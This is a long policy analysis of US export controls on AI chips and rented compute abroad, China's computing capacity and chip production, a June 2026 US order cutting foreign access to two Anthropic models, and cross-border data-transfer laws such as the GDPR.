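The threshold equals about 750 H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The same limit allows 333 B200s, enough to fill four standard 72-chip racks. The 758 H100s need only about 1.3 megawatts, including their share of the other equipment. On the assumptions used earlier for the gigawatt example, they could do about 2e24 FLOP in a hundred days, roughly a tenth of GPT-4's training compute and 1/250 of Grok 4's. A company could use them to adapt an existing model or run small experiments, but not to train a competitive new one. If the suitcase engineers' servers each held eight H100s, they had three times the limit.

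The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold. The new threshold is also stricter because it covers total capacity rather than one year's purchases.

### Gaps and legal doubts

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out in May that BIS has few powers over these data centres, even those owned by subsidiaries of foreign companies. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* notes that Chinese companies can therefore still lease data centres in the United States, where US officials could at least see who the customers were.

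Lawyers also doubt that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. BIS had asked Congress for power over remote access, but only the House of Representatives passed a bill granting it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls it notable that BIS went ahead anyway. BIS also says the 2023 rules always required a licence where a Chinese company was the buyer or used more than half of a data centre's compute, and it invites companies that broke them to report themselves. A court might not accept that reading of the rules, given BIS's earlier advice.

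Companies reacted before any court could act. The Financial Times reported on 26 November that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Two days earlier, the US government had blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company it suspects of diverting Nvidia chips to China, along with six related companies. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that Malaysia then told its data centres not to serve any of the seven companies. The Chinese developer Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia. At late November's hourly price, $150 million would have rented about 1,800 B200s for a year, over five times the threshold.

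### How much compute China has

In Epoch AI's 2025 figures, China had 15% of the world's AI computing power, about a fifth of the American share. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official Chinese count of 788 exaFLOP per second in June 2025, equal to about 800,000 H100s. The research firm IDC expected 1,037 exaFLOP per second by the end of that year, or about a million H100s, which would be 5% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by then. The 15% and 5% estimates count different things, and the official total may leave out chips that companies obtained unofficially.

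IDC also forecasts slow growth in China, with capacity rising about 39% a year to reach 2,782 exaFLOP a second in 2028. The world's AI capacity has been growing 2.3-fold a year, so China's share would fall quickly if both rates held. But IDC published this forecast in 2025, before it was clear how much Chinese companies would spend.

IFP estimated in October 2026 that rented foreign data centres would supply about 24% of China's computing capacity at the end of the year, with three-quarters of that rented capacity in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. Before the new rule, IFP forecast that at the end of 2027 China would rent nearly a third of its advanced compute abroad and get another 7% from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*.

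These forecasts give a rough estimate of how long the new rule could delay China. UA.News puts the rented share of China's compute at 31% at the end of 2027. If China lost all of that and replaced none, it would have 69% of the compute it otherwise would. With compute growing 2.3-fold a year, that is a delay of a little over five months. At IDC's 39% a year, it is more than 13 months. The real loss should be smaller, because BIS may grant some licences and companies will find some other chips. But the rented chips are mostly the advanced Nvidia ones that Chinese developers prefer for training, so losing them could hurt new models more than the drop in total compute suggests.

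Smuggling is harder to measure. The Economist estimated that $1 billion worth of banned chips entered China in about three months in 2025, in an article Mint republished as *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia came to $12 billion, though nobody has shown how many of those chips ended up in China. IFP's 7% figure suggests that smuggling matters much less than renting did.

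### Chinese-made chips

China's own output of AI chips was small in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* (2025) reports an estimate that Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, would make about 200,000 Ascend 910B chips that year, while American companies planned to deploy over 14 million AI processors. The estimate assumes the same production as the year before. SMIC does not publish its yield, the share of dies that work. It lacks ASML's EUV machines, so it has to print the finest layers in several passes, and each extra pass can ruin more dies. Raising the yield from 20% to 40% would double the number of chips from the same wafers, so output could rise quickly without new factories.

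The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026, with foreign suppliers falling from 34% to 21%. Chinese suppliers' share can rise without any extra output, so the forecast doesn't prove that domestic chips have succeeded, although it is often read that way. For example, if Chinese suppliers sold 66 units in both 2025 and 2026 while foreign sales fell from 34 units to about 18, the Chinese share would still rise from 66% to 79%.

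There is better evidence on the quality of Chinese chips than on their quantity. According to Finansavisen's *Financial Times* (2025), a Norwegian summary of that newspaper's report, the authorities encouraged DeepSeek to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it could not complete a successful run even after Huawei sent engineers to help. It used Nvidia chips for training instead and Huawei's for inference. Slow data labelling also delayed the model. Ritwik Gupta of the University of California, Berkeley, told the newspaper that these were growing pains and that training leading models on Huawei chips was only a matter of time.

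Demand for domestic chips now exceeds what Chinese factories can supply. *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes all three companies moving part of their 2027 budgets after the November rule. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia hardware and may move up to half of that to domestic chips. TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and steered the designers towards much older processes, so more of the work falls to SMIC, which has faced limits on expanding.

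### What Chinese developers say

Chinese developers were complaining about running their models before they complained about training them. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, it admitted within days that the service was very slow. DeepSeek reportedly held back a model that summer to avoid the same problem. The Economist argued that this difficulty helps explain why Chinese developers release their models' weights, since foreign companies with enough chips can then serve users the developers cannot.

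Complaints about training became more specific after the November rule. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. It expects that interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, a person told Reuters in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The same person thought Chinese data centres could not make up the shortfall and that Kimi K4 might not appear until around the middle of 2027. Another developer, Z.ai, missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and the new rule may push the release into 2027.

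The rule did not cause Z.ai's delay, because the model was already late before anyone could have applied it. One of Reuters's sources partly blamed the delay on better safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. The person familiar with Moonshot's work said the company had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead.

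Executives at the larger companies also expect to fall behind. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the rule, "It sets everyone back in China." Alibaba's chief executive said the company might lower its long-term target of 20 GW of data centres. Reuters's sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. This is stronger evidence than the startups' warnings, because companies don't usually lower investors' expectations of their spending to influence Washington.

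### The gap between American and Chinese models

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so this is a rough measure of China's lag. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimates a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws.

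These gaps are much smaller than the gap in compute. If American compute is about five times China's and grows 2.3-fold a year, China now has what the United States had almost two years ago. Chinese models lag by only four to seven months, so Chinese developers must be getting more out of their chips than their total compute would suggest, getting help from elsewhere, or, probably, both.

According to the delayed-effect view, export controls are only starting to slow China. Chips last for years, so those bought before each ban are still useful. DeepSeek bought many Nvidia chips early and still trains its models in China. Renting kept other Chinese developers supplied with computing power until November 2026. A shortage will also matter more as training runs grow. The 570,000 H100s in the earlier gigawatt example equal over 70% of the computing power in China's official count of June 2025.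 A developer with only a tenth of those chips would have to make its training runs ten times smaller or ten times longer.

Supporters of this view can always move the predicted date, which weakens their case. The view deserves more weight now that the predictions include specific dates, such as Moonshot's estimate of mid-2027.

The opposite view is that controls made Chinese developers more efficient and gave Chinese chipmakers customers they would not otherwise have had. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who had a lot of sales at stake, calls the controls a failure and says his company's share of China's market for AI hardware fell from 95% to zero. That is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's figure of 21% for foreign suppliers, unless almost all of that share went to Nvidia's competitors. *China’s Z.ai and America’s Self-Defeating AI Strategy* (2025), an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, emphasized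 that Z.ai's GLM-4.5 runs on only eight H20 chips. That is the number needed to run the finished model, and it doesn't show how many Z.ai used to train it.

Z.ai's GLM-5.4, released in late November 2026, is a better example. The company says a new design lets the 750-billion-parameter model match models three or four times its size. If outside tests confirm this, a shortage of chips may well have encouraged the work, but American developers can use the same methods once Z.ai publishes them, and they have more chips. China had a national plan to replace foreign technology before the controls, and Beijing itself turned away the H20, so the controls probably added to existing demand for Huawei's chips.

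The two views differ mostly on timing. Moving Tencent's money to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers does not produce more chips in 2027 if their factories are already full, but it may pay for more factories by 2030.

### Why the model gap cannot decide it

Both views predict a small gap today, one because the controls have not yet taken full effect and the other because they have failed. The gap could also change for reasons unrelated to China's chip supply. If OpenAI pauses training or shelves a model, as it did in September 2026, the gap narrows even if Chinese developers do nothing differently. If American companies get better at blocking distillation, the gap widens even if China's supply of compute stays the same. Comparisons of released models may also miss part of the lead, because companies keep some models back.

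How much ability a lag in months represents also depends on how fast the leader improves. At a pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a four-month lag is about five points. If American models sped up to 28 points a year and Chinese models stayed four months behind, the difference in ability would double.

The November rule allows a more direct comparison because it affects some Chinese developers far more than others. Moonshot rents its compute and prefers overseas providers, while DeepSeek trains in China on chips it already owns. If Moonshot's releases slow to one a year after February 2027 while DeepSeek's keep their pace, lost compute is the most likely cause, especially if tighter distillation safeguards affect both equally. The difference could still be chance, so the comparison should include the other large developers, ranked by how much of their compute they rented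 abroad in 2026. Outside estimates of the training compute behind each new model would also help. If compute fell, steady scores would suggest better methods and lower scores would suggest a shortage.

The claim about domestic chips can be tested by how much compute Chinese factories add by the end of 2027, measured in H100-equivalents that developers actually use for training. By IFP's forecast, replacing the lost rentals would take enough new chips to supply about 31% of China's advanced compute, on top of what the factories would have made anyway. This test works only if the rule restricts rentals in practice. BIS could grant most of the licences that operators request before 17 February, and Chinese companies would then keep renting much as before.

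## What happens when models cannot cross borders?

A country that is short of chips can still use AI models trained elsewhere if it can get access to them. American export controls dealt mainly with chips until 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from accessing its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, calls this the first export control to target specific AI models. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, and they stayed off for 19 days.

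### How a model crosses a border

The most complete way to move a model is to copy its weights, which take up little storage considering what they cost to produce. A model with 3 trillion parameters, stored in 8-bit numbers, takes up 3 terabytes and would fit on three of the 60 hard drives that Chinese engineers carried to Malaysia in 2025. The developer can't take back a copy once someone else has it.

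People abroad can also use a model over a network while the weights stay on the developer's servers, which lets the developer close an account at any time. Users can still copy some of the model's abilities by training another model on its outputs, a method called distillation.

A foreign employee can also gain access to a model that never leaves the country. American law treats showing controlled technology to such an employee as a "deemed export", much as if the company had sent it abroad.

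Copying weights to another country is an export in the ordinary sense, though it needs a licence only if the rules list the item or bar the recipient. But in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that using software on a remote server is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Mayer Brown, those opinions were still on the BIS website when the June order arrived.

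| How a foreigner gets the model | Usual treatment | January 2025 rule | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the weights | Export | Licence for the most advanced closed models | Licence |
| Use over a network | Not an export | Not covered | Licence |
| Work as an employee | Export if the technology is controlled | Exempt for permanent staff of companies based in the US and 18 partners | Licence |

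### The control on weights that nobody enforced

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also required a licence to send the weights of a closed model trained with more than 1e26 FLOP to any other country. BIS used training compute as a rough measure of a model's ability. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the threshold was about double the compute used to train the most advanced models at the time. xAI passed it the following month with Grok 3.

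BIS would normally have refused a licence if the recipient or its parent company had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 partners such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies from those 19 places needed no licence if they stored the weights securely and kept them out of China and other embargoed countries. The rule also covered models that foreign companies had trained on controlled American chips.

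The US framework for AI diffusion exempted open-weight models from its licence requirement. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that a licence can't control weights that are freely available to the public. The government could instead have required a licence before publication, but the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, had advised it to collect evidence on the risks of open models and change its approach only if those risks became significant enough.

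BIS extended the same reasoning to closed models. If matching the best open-weight model would have taken 3e26 FLOP, a closed model trained with less than that was exempt from the control, because blocking it would not have denied anyone a capability. A company that built a closed model on top of an open one that had used 3e26 FLOP could add up to 1e26, a quarter of the new total, before it needed a licence. The control would therefore have covered only closed models that were ahead of the best open ones, a lead Epoch AI now puts at about four months.

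The rule would probably have changed less than its worldwide reach suggests. The leading closed developers sell access to their models over a network, which the rule did not restrict, and they rarely hand over their weights. A licence requirement also does not stop theft. The security conditions for storing weights were perhaps more useful, but they were not due to apply until January 2026.

In May 2025, around the date when companies had to start complying, the Trump administration told BIS officials not to enforce the rule. BIS called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. The November 2026 rule on rented chips deleted the control on weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and the part on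 foreign-made models, according to Holland & Knight. This left the United States without a standing control written for model weights. The November rule still affects finished models indirectly, because a data centre abroad may need a licence for the chips it uses to supply models to Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

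### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which AI companies could voluntarily work with the government on the release of powerful models. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share most of their technical foundations. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with added safeguards, including limits on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners.

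The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It was an "is-informed letter", which lets the department impose a licence requirement on one company without writing a general rule. Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign staff. According to press reports summarised by Mayer Brown, another American company had told senior officials that researchers could get round the safeguards against using the model for cyberattacks.

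In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had reviewed what it believed to be the evidence, and thought that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. The government has not published its own account of the evidence, so outsiders have only the account of Anthropic, which wanted access to its model restored.

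The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality. It could perhaps have blocked connections from abroad, but the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, such as a Canadian working in Ohio. Anthropic therefore shut off both models for all users and left its older models running.

On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the approved partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the model that ordinary customers used, stayed off. On the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI was responding to a request, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts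 restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, and called the limited release a short-term step, although some commentators have described it as a second restriction.

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

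### Was the order lawful?

The department relied on two powers. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown sees some factual support for the second ground, given the models' reported cyber abilities. But that regulation concerns particular countries, and the order applied to foreigners from every country, which the firm calls unprecedented. The order therefore covered people who are hard to describe as military-intelligence risks, such as a Canadian accountant.

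The first ground has a different problem. Export law defines controlled "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, such as a machine tool. The department did not name any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary. It also treated network use as a release of technology, which contradicted its own advisory opinions. At the time, Congress was still considering a remote-access bill that BIS had requested, though the government could reply that the bill would only clarify an existing power.

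Anthropic's objection was more about procedure. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a transparent process based on technical facts. It also argued that no developer can make a model impossible to misuse, so the same standard would halt new releases across the industry. That prediction was probably too strong, because if Anthropic is right about safeguards, the department must have accepted imperfect ones when it lifted the order.

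Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside, partly on the ground that it exceeded the government's powers. The case was still pending when the controls ended on 30 June. Courts usually decline to rule on an order that no longer exists unless the plaintiff shows that a similar one is likely, so the court may never decide whether using a model over a network is an export. In November BIS took the safer course of requiring licences for the hardware that makes remote use possible.

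Mayer Brown suggests that in future BIS could instead publish a control specifying which technical abilities make a model a concern, so that every developer would know the threshold in advance.

### Did customers move to Chinese models?

Alvin Graylin, a Stanford fellow, and Jon Rosenwasser, a former US intelligence budget official, argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that the order sent customers looking for alternatives. They list several responses. The day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model and advertised that customers anywhere could run it on their own hardware. The city government of Rio de Janeiro then published a model built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. In Japan, Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as free of export-control risk. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to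 use open-weight models to "control their fate".

These announcements by sellers are poor evidence about buyers. Nobody trains and tests a model overnight, so Z.ai must have had GLM-5.2 nearly ready before the order and could change only the marketing within a day.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. Nearly all of that rise came before the order. It averaged a little over 3 percentage points a month over 18 months, so the existing trend alone would have added about 2 points during the 18 days the order was in force. OpenRouter also attracts developers who like to compare models and prices, and its data exclude people who buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. Singapore and the United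 Arab Emirates had also built national models on Qwen before the order, and Graylin and Rosenwasser do not show that it influenced either choice.

The claim that buyers left because of the order is unproven, and revenue figures are evidence against it. Epoch AI's August figures imply that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $47 billion in May to between $60 billion and $65 billion. A company that grows by about a third in three months has probably not lost many customers, though American growth could hide losses abroad. It would also be surprising if many had left so soon, because a company that has built software around one model needs months to test and adopt another.

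### Limits set by companies and other governments

Some developers restrict their models by country even when no law requires it. OpenAI began blocking access from China to its programming interface in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred any company more than half owned by firms based in China or another unsupported country, wherever the company operates. Developers can enforce such limits only as well as they can identify their customers. Anthropic has reported suspected Chinese distillation of its models, which suggests that determined users still get in.

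Companies sometimes withhold models from friendly countries because of those countries' laws. In 2024 Meta refused to license its open-weight models that handle images to European companies, and blamed unpredictable European regulation. Europeans could still download copies from elsewhere, but a business that did so risked a lawsuit.

Some governments have also restricted Chinese models. After DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and Australia and Taiwan barred the service from government devices. These measures targeted an app that sent users' data to China. They did little to stop the use of DeepSeek's model, because Microsoft and Amazon soon offered the same weights from their own data centres. A ban on the weights themselves would be much harder to enforce, since a company can run a downloaded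 model on a private server without telling anyone.

China also controls exports of AI technology. Since 2020, companies have needed a licence to transfer some AI software abroad, such as the kind that recommends videos. This gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok's American business. Beijing had a similar aim when it forced Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus. Yet Z.ai could offer GLM-5.2 worldwide in June 2026. Beijing has so far been stricter about company sales and researchers' travel than about the publication of model weights.

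### Security gained, use and trust lost

The security gain from blocking a model depends on what it lets users do that the models still available to them don't. In the case of the June order, Anthropic says there was no such difference. An independent body could test this claim by giving the same cyber tasks to Fable 5 with its safeguards bypassed, to the best rival closed models and to the best open-weight models. The order protected nobody if Fable 5 did no better than the others, but Anthropic's main defence fails if it did much better.

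Even a perfect ban would help for only a limited time, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Those months may still be valuable if defenders use them to find and fix weaknesses first. This is the best argument for the arrangement of 26 June, when operators of critical infrastructure had Mythos 5 and the public had neither model. To measure the gain, officials would need to count the serious flaws that those operators fixed before a comparable open model appeared.

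Open models weaken every such measure, and the government still leaves them alone. The voluntary review framework that the White House completed in August apparently does not cover them, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. This may be because officials want more American open models to compete with Chinese ones.

The direct effect of the June order was to cut every customer off from the two models for 19 days, though most could switch to older versions of Claude or to a competitor. The effect on research was probably small as well. If half of Anthropic's researchers had lost all AI help for the 14 days until the exemption, and AI normally doubled their output, the company would have lost three and a half days of research. Both assumptions overstate the loss, since the older models still worked and Anthropic judged in August that AI had not yet doubled its research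 speed. Graylin and Rosenwasser warn that a ban on foreign nationals shuts most engineers at American laboratories out of their own best models, citing estimates that up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born. They overstate the ban's reach, because many foreign-born engineers are now citizens or permanent residents, whom export law does not count as foreign.

A longer order, or one covering several developers, would do much more harm. Developers might also prepare for the next order by checking users' nationality, which Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider. A future order could then cut off foreigners but not Americans, which would reduce the harm at home and do more damage to trust abroad.

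Lost trust is the hardest effect to measure, because customers may stay with a supplier while quietly arranging a replacement, and total sales would not show this. Better signs would be the share of new foreign contracts that require a second supplier, and the share of foreign governments that choose an American model for a new national system. During the shutdown, Anthropic's American and foreign customers lost the same models for the same 19 days, but only the foreign ones learned that Washington could cut them off because of their nationality. If foreign customers' spending on Claude grew more slowly than American customers' spending after June, by more than any earlier gap, the difference would be a fair estimate of the trust lost because of the order. Anthropic could calculate it from its billing records.

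## Do limits on data transfers hold back AI?

Governments restrict the movement of data as well as chips and models. Most laws that limit data transfers protect personal information, and many predate chatbots. They also apply when a developer uses a data centre abroad to train a model on people's records or answer their questions.

A storage rule makes a company keep certain data on servers inside the country. China's Cybersecurity Law has imposed one on operators of key infrastructure since June 2017, according to Networks Asia's *New China Cybersecurity Law comes with data protection fangs*. A conditional rule lets data leave if the company meets certain requirements, such as signing a contract that binds the recipient. A ban stops companies from giving data to recipients in named countries, whatever the recipients promise. The table shows how each could affect AI. Fine-tuning means training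 a finished model further on a narrower set of data.

| Rule | Collecting training data | Fine-tuning on customers' records | Serving users from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Affects data from the operators it covers, rarely public web pages | The developer needs chips in the country | Covered operators need a model that runs locally |
| Conditions | Affects personal data gathered from users | Customer and developer need a contract or approval | Every question containing personal details may be a transfer |
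| Ban | Developers in the named countries can't buy the data | Their developers can't work on the records | Customers can't send them the data |

### The EU and its agreement with the United States

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, lets personal data go freely to any country whose data protection the European Commission has judged adequate. For the United States, that judgment covers only companies that join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which the Commission approved in July 2023. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that the framework had more than 3,700 participants in November 2026. Other companies can use the tools in Article 46 of the GDPR, such as standard contractual clauses or binding rules within a corporate group.

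The EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework is the third of its kind. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the first two, in 2015 and 2020, because American surveillance practices did not meet EU standards, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025). Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, challenged the third, but a lower court rejected his case on 3 September 2025. He appealed the following month. He argues that the American body that hears Europeans' complaints is not an independent court, and that US intelligence agencies can collect data in bulk without prior approval, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025). The Court of Justice had not ruled on the appeal by 19 November 2026.

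The US Supreme Court gave critics of the framework another argument when it let President Trump dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, because the framework relies on that commission to make companies keep their promises. In July the board of EU privacy regulators asked the European Commission to review the framework. US and EU officials told a conference in November that the ruling made no practical difference, though they were defending their own agreement. The campaigner Max Schrems, whose cases brought down the two earlier agreements, is preparing a new case.

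If the framework fell, American companies would probably turn to the standard clauses, which *Third Time's the Charm?* (Satish, 2026) describes as more costly and less flexible. Companies that rely on Article 46 have to show that data will be properly protected in the receiving country, so if the court found American surveillance law inadequate, the clauses would be weakened too. European businesses that use American models would then have to find a provider that processes their data in Europe.

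### China's thresholds

In March 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China relaxed the country's rules on sending data abroad in its *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024). The requirements depend on how many people's information a company has sent abroad since 1 January of the current year.

| What the company sends abroad | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary personal information on fewer than 100,000 people | No filing or approval |
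| Ordinary information on 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive information on fewer than 10,000 | A standard contract or a certificate |
| Ordinary information on more than 1 million people, or sensitive information on 10,000 or more | A government security assessment, valid for three years |
| "Important data" in any amount | A government security assessment |

Operators of critical infrastructure need the assessment for any personal information they send abroad, unless an exemption applies. Companies may assume their data is not "important" until the authorities tell them otherwise. They can also process foreigners' data in China and send it back without these steps if they add no Chinese personal or important data. A Chinese developer could therefore fine-tune a model for a foreign customer and return it fairly easily.

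China's data-transfer rules make it harder to serve Chinese users from abroad. The rules exempt transfers needed to fulfil a contract with the user, such as a hotel booking in another country. But Mondaq's *Checking In, Checking Out* describes official guidance that a domestic booking does not qualify merely because the company's servers are abroad. By the same reasoning, a company could not claim the exemption just because its chatbot runs in a foreign data centre.

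Since 20 August 2026, companies in China that handle important data have had to assess their security risks every year. Officials have given AI model training as an example of a change that could call for an extra assessment, according to The National Law Review's *China Newsletter* (2026).

### The American rule on sensitive data

The US Justice Department's rule took effect on 8 April 2025, and its audit and reporting duties began in October. It covers government-related data and bulk data on Americans, including their genomes, locations, fingerprints and other biometrics, health and finances. According to MeriTalk, the rule names six countries: China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. It also applies to people and companies that those countries own or control, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by buying through a subsidiary elsewhere.

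The US Department of Justice's data security rule still allows American companies to make some kinds of deal if they meet security requirements. The department's *Data Security* page describes the programme as "effectively export controls" and lists AI development by foreign adversaries among the risks. The rule could stop a Chinese developer from buying a large set of American medical records. It is much less likely to affect general language models, because these learn mostly from public text that anyone can collect.

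### The TikTok case

Ireland's Data Protection Commission regulates TikTok for the EU because the company has its European base in Ireland. In April 2025 it concluded that TikTok had broken the GDPR by letting staff in China see European users' data. Nobody disputes that staff in China could remotely access some European data that TikTok stored outside China, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok challenge to DPC privacy breach finding opens before High Court* (2026). The regulator treated this remote access as a data transfer. An AI developer whose engineers read users' conversations from another country could face the same problem.

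The €530 million fine consisted of €485 million for failing to ensure adequate protection and €45 million for not properly telling users about the transfers, according to PPC Land's *TikTok wins delay on order blocking China data access during appeal*. The regulator also gave TikTok six months to comply or stop the transfers. TikTok told the court that this order would cost it $3 billion, about five times the fine.

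In June 2026 the High Court upheld the findings and the fine but told the regulator to reconsider the order to stop the transfers, according to The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*. Irish courts had already let the transfers continue during the appeal. More than a year after the regulator's decision, the data was apparently still flowing, so the immediate effect on TikTok was financial rather than a loss of access.

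### How the GDPR changed companies' use of data

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, 2024) measured the effect of the GDPR using one of the largest cloud providers' records on a sample of 37,304 companies, about half of them in the EU. They compared EU companies with American ones in the same industry that had used similar amounts of cloud services before the law. The two groups had followed similar trends until then, so the gap that opened afterwards is a reasonable estimate of the law's effect.

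Two years after the GDPR took effect, EU companies stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than comparable American companies. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the law raised the cost of data by 22% on average, and by 28% for software companies. They also found that computing is a poor substitute for data, with an elasticity of substitution between 0.32 and 0.44, so companies that cut back on data had less use for computing too.

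The effect on total costs was small, because companies spend far more on computing than on storing data. Production costs rose by 0.6% for software companies, 0.2% for services and 0.1% for manufacturers. These increases still came to about €18 billion a year across the EU industries in the study.

These results are only indirect evidence about AI. The main comparison ends in March 2020, before companies could use modern chatbots. It covers the whole GDPR, including duties to keep records and delete data on request, so it can't isolate the effect of the transfer rules. It also leaves out companies that used data centres on both sides of the Atlantic, which would include the largest AI developers. In the sample, the law raised costs less for larger companies and for those that used more computing. If that pattern holds for AI, the law raises costs proportionally less for frontier developers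 than for small European software companies.

Demirer and colleagues also summarise several studies that found the GDPR reduced investment in technology start-ups and led developers to withdraw apps. Another study they summarise, by Zhuo and co-authors, found no short-term effect on internet connections between countries with and without the GDPR.

### Building locally

A company can comply with a storage rule by running its model inside the country. Sixteen of Nvidia's B300 chips have enough memory to hold a 3-trillion-parameter model (3 terabytes), and a second set would keep the service going if the first failed. At the late-November rental price of $10.85 an hour per chip, the 32 chips would cost about $3 million a year. That is trivial in a large market, but 10,000 subscribers paying $20 a month would bring in only $2.4 million a year.

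Separate sites also waste capacity in large markets. Suppose Europe and the United States each need 100 megawatts at their busiest hour, but only 50 megawatts while the other is busiest. A shared fleet could serve both with 150 megawatts, while separate fleets would need 200. At about $7 billion a year per gigawatt, the extra 50 megawatts would cost about $350 million a year.

Storing data on local servers doesn't satisfy limits on data transfers if engineers abroad can still see the data, as TikTok found. Companies building a local data centre in Malaysia or Brazil may now also need an American export licence for the chips.

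A customer can also run the model where its data is stored. A German bank, for example, could download an open-weight model and fine-tune it on its own servers without sending loan records outside the bank. The bank would need its own chips and engineers, and its model would be a few months behind the best closed ones.

### Training without pooling the data

When several organisations hold the records, federated learning can train one model for all of them. A coordinator sends the current model to every site, each site trains it on its own records, and the sites return their new weights. The coordinator averages these and starts another round. If site k holds nₖ of the n records and returns weights wₖ, the new model is

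w = (n₁/n) × w₁ + (n₂/n) × w₂ + …

so a hospital with half the records has half the influence.

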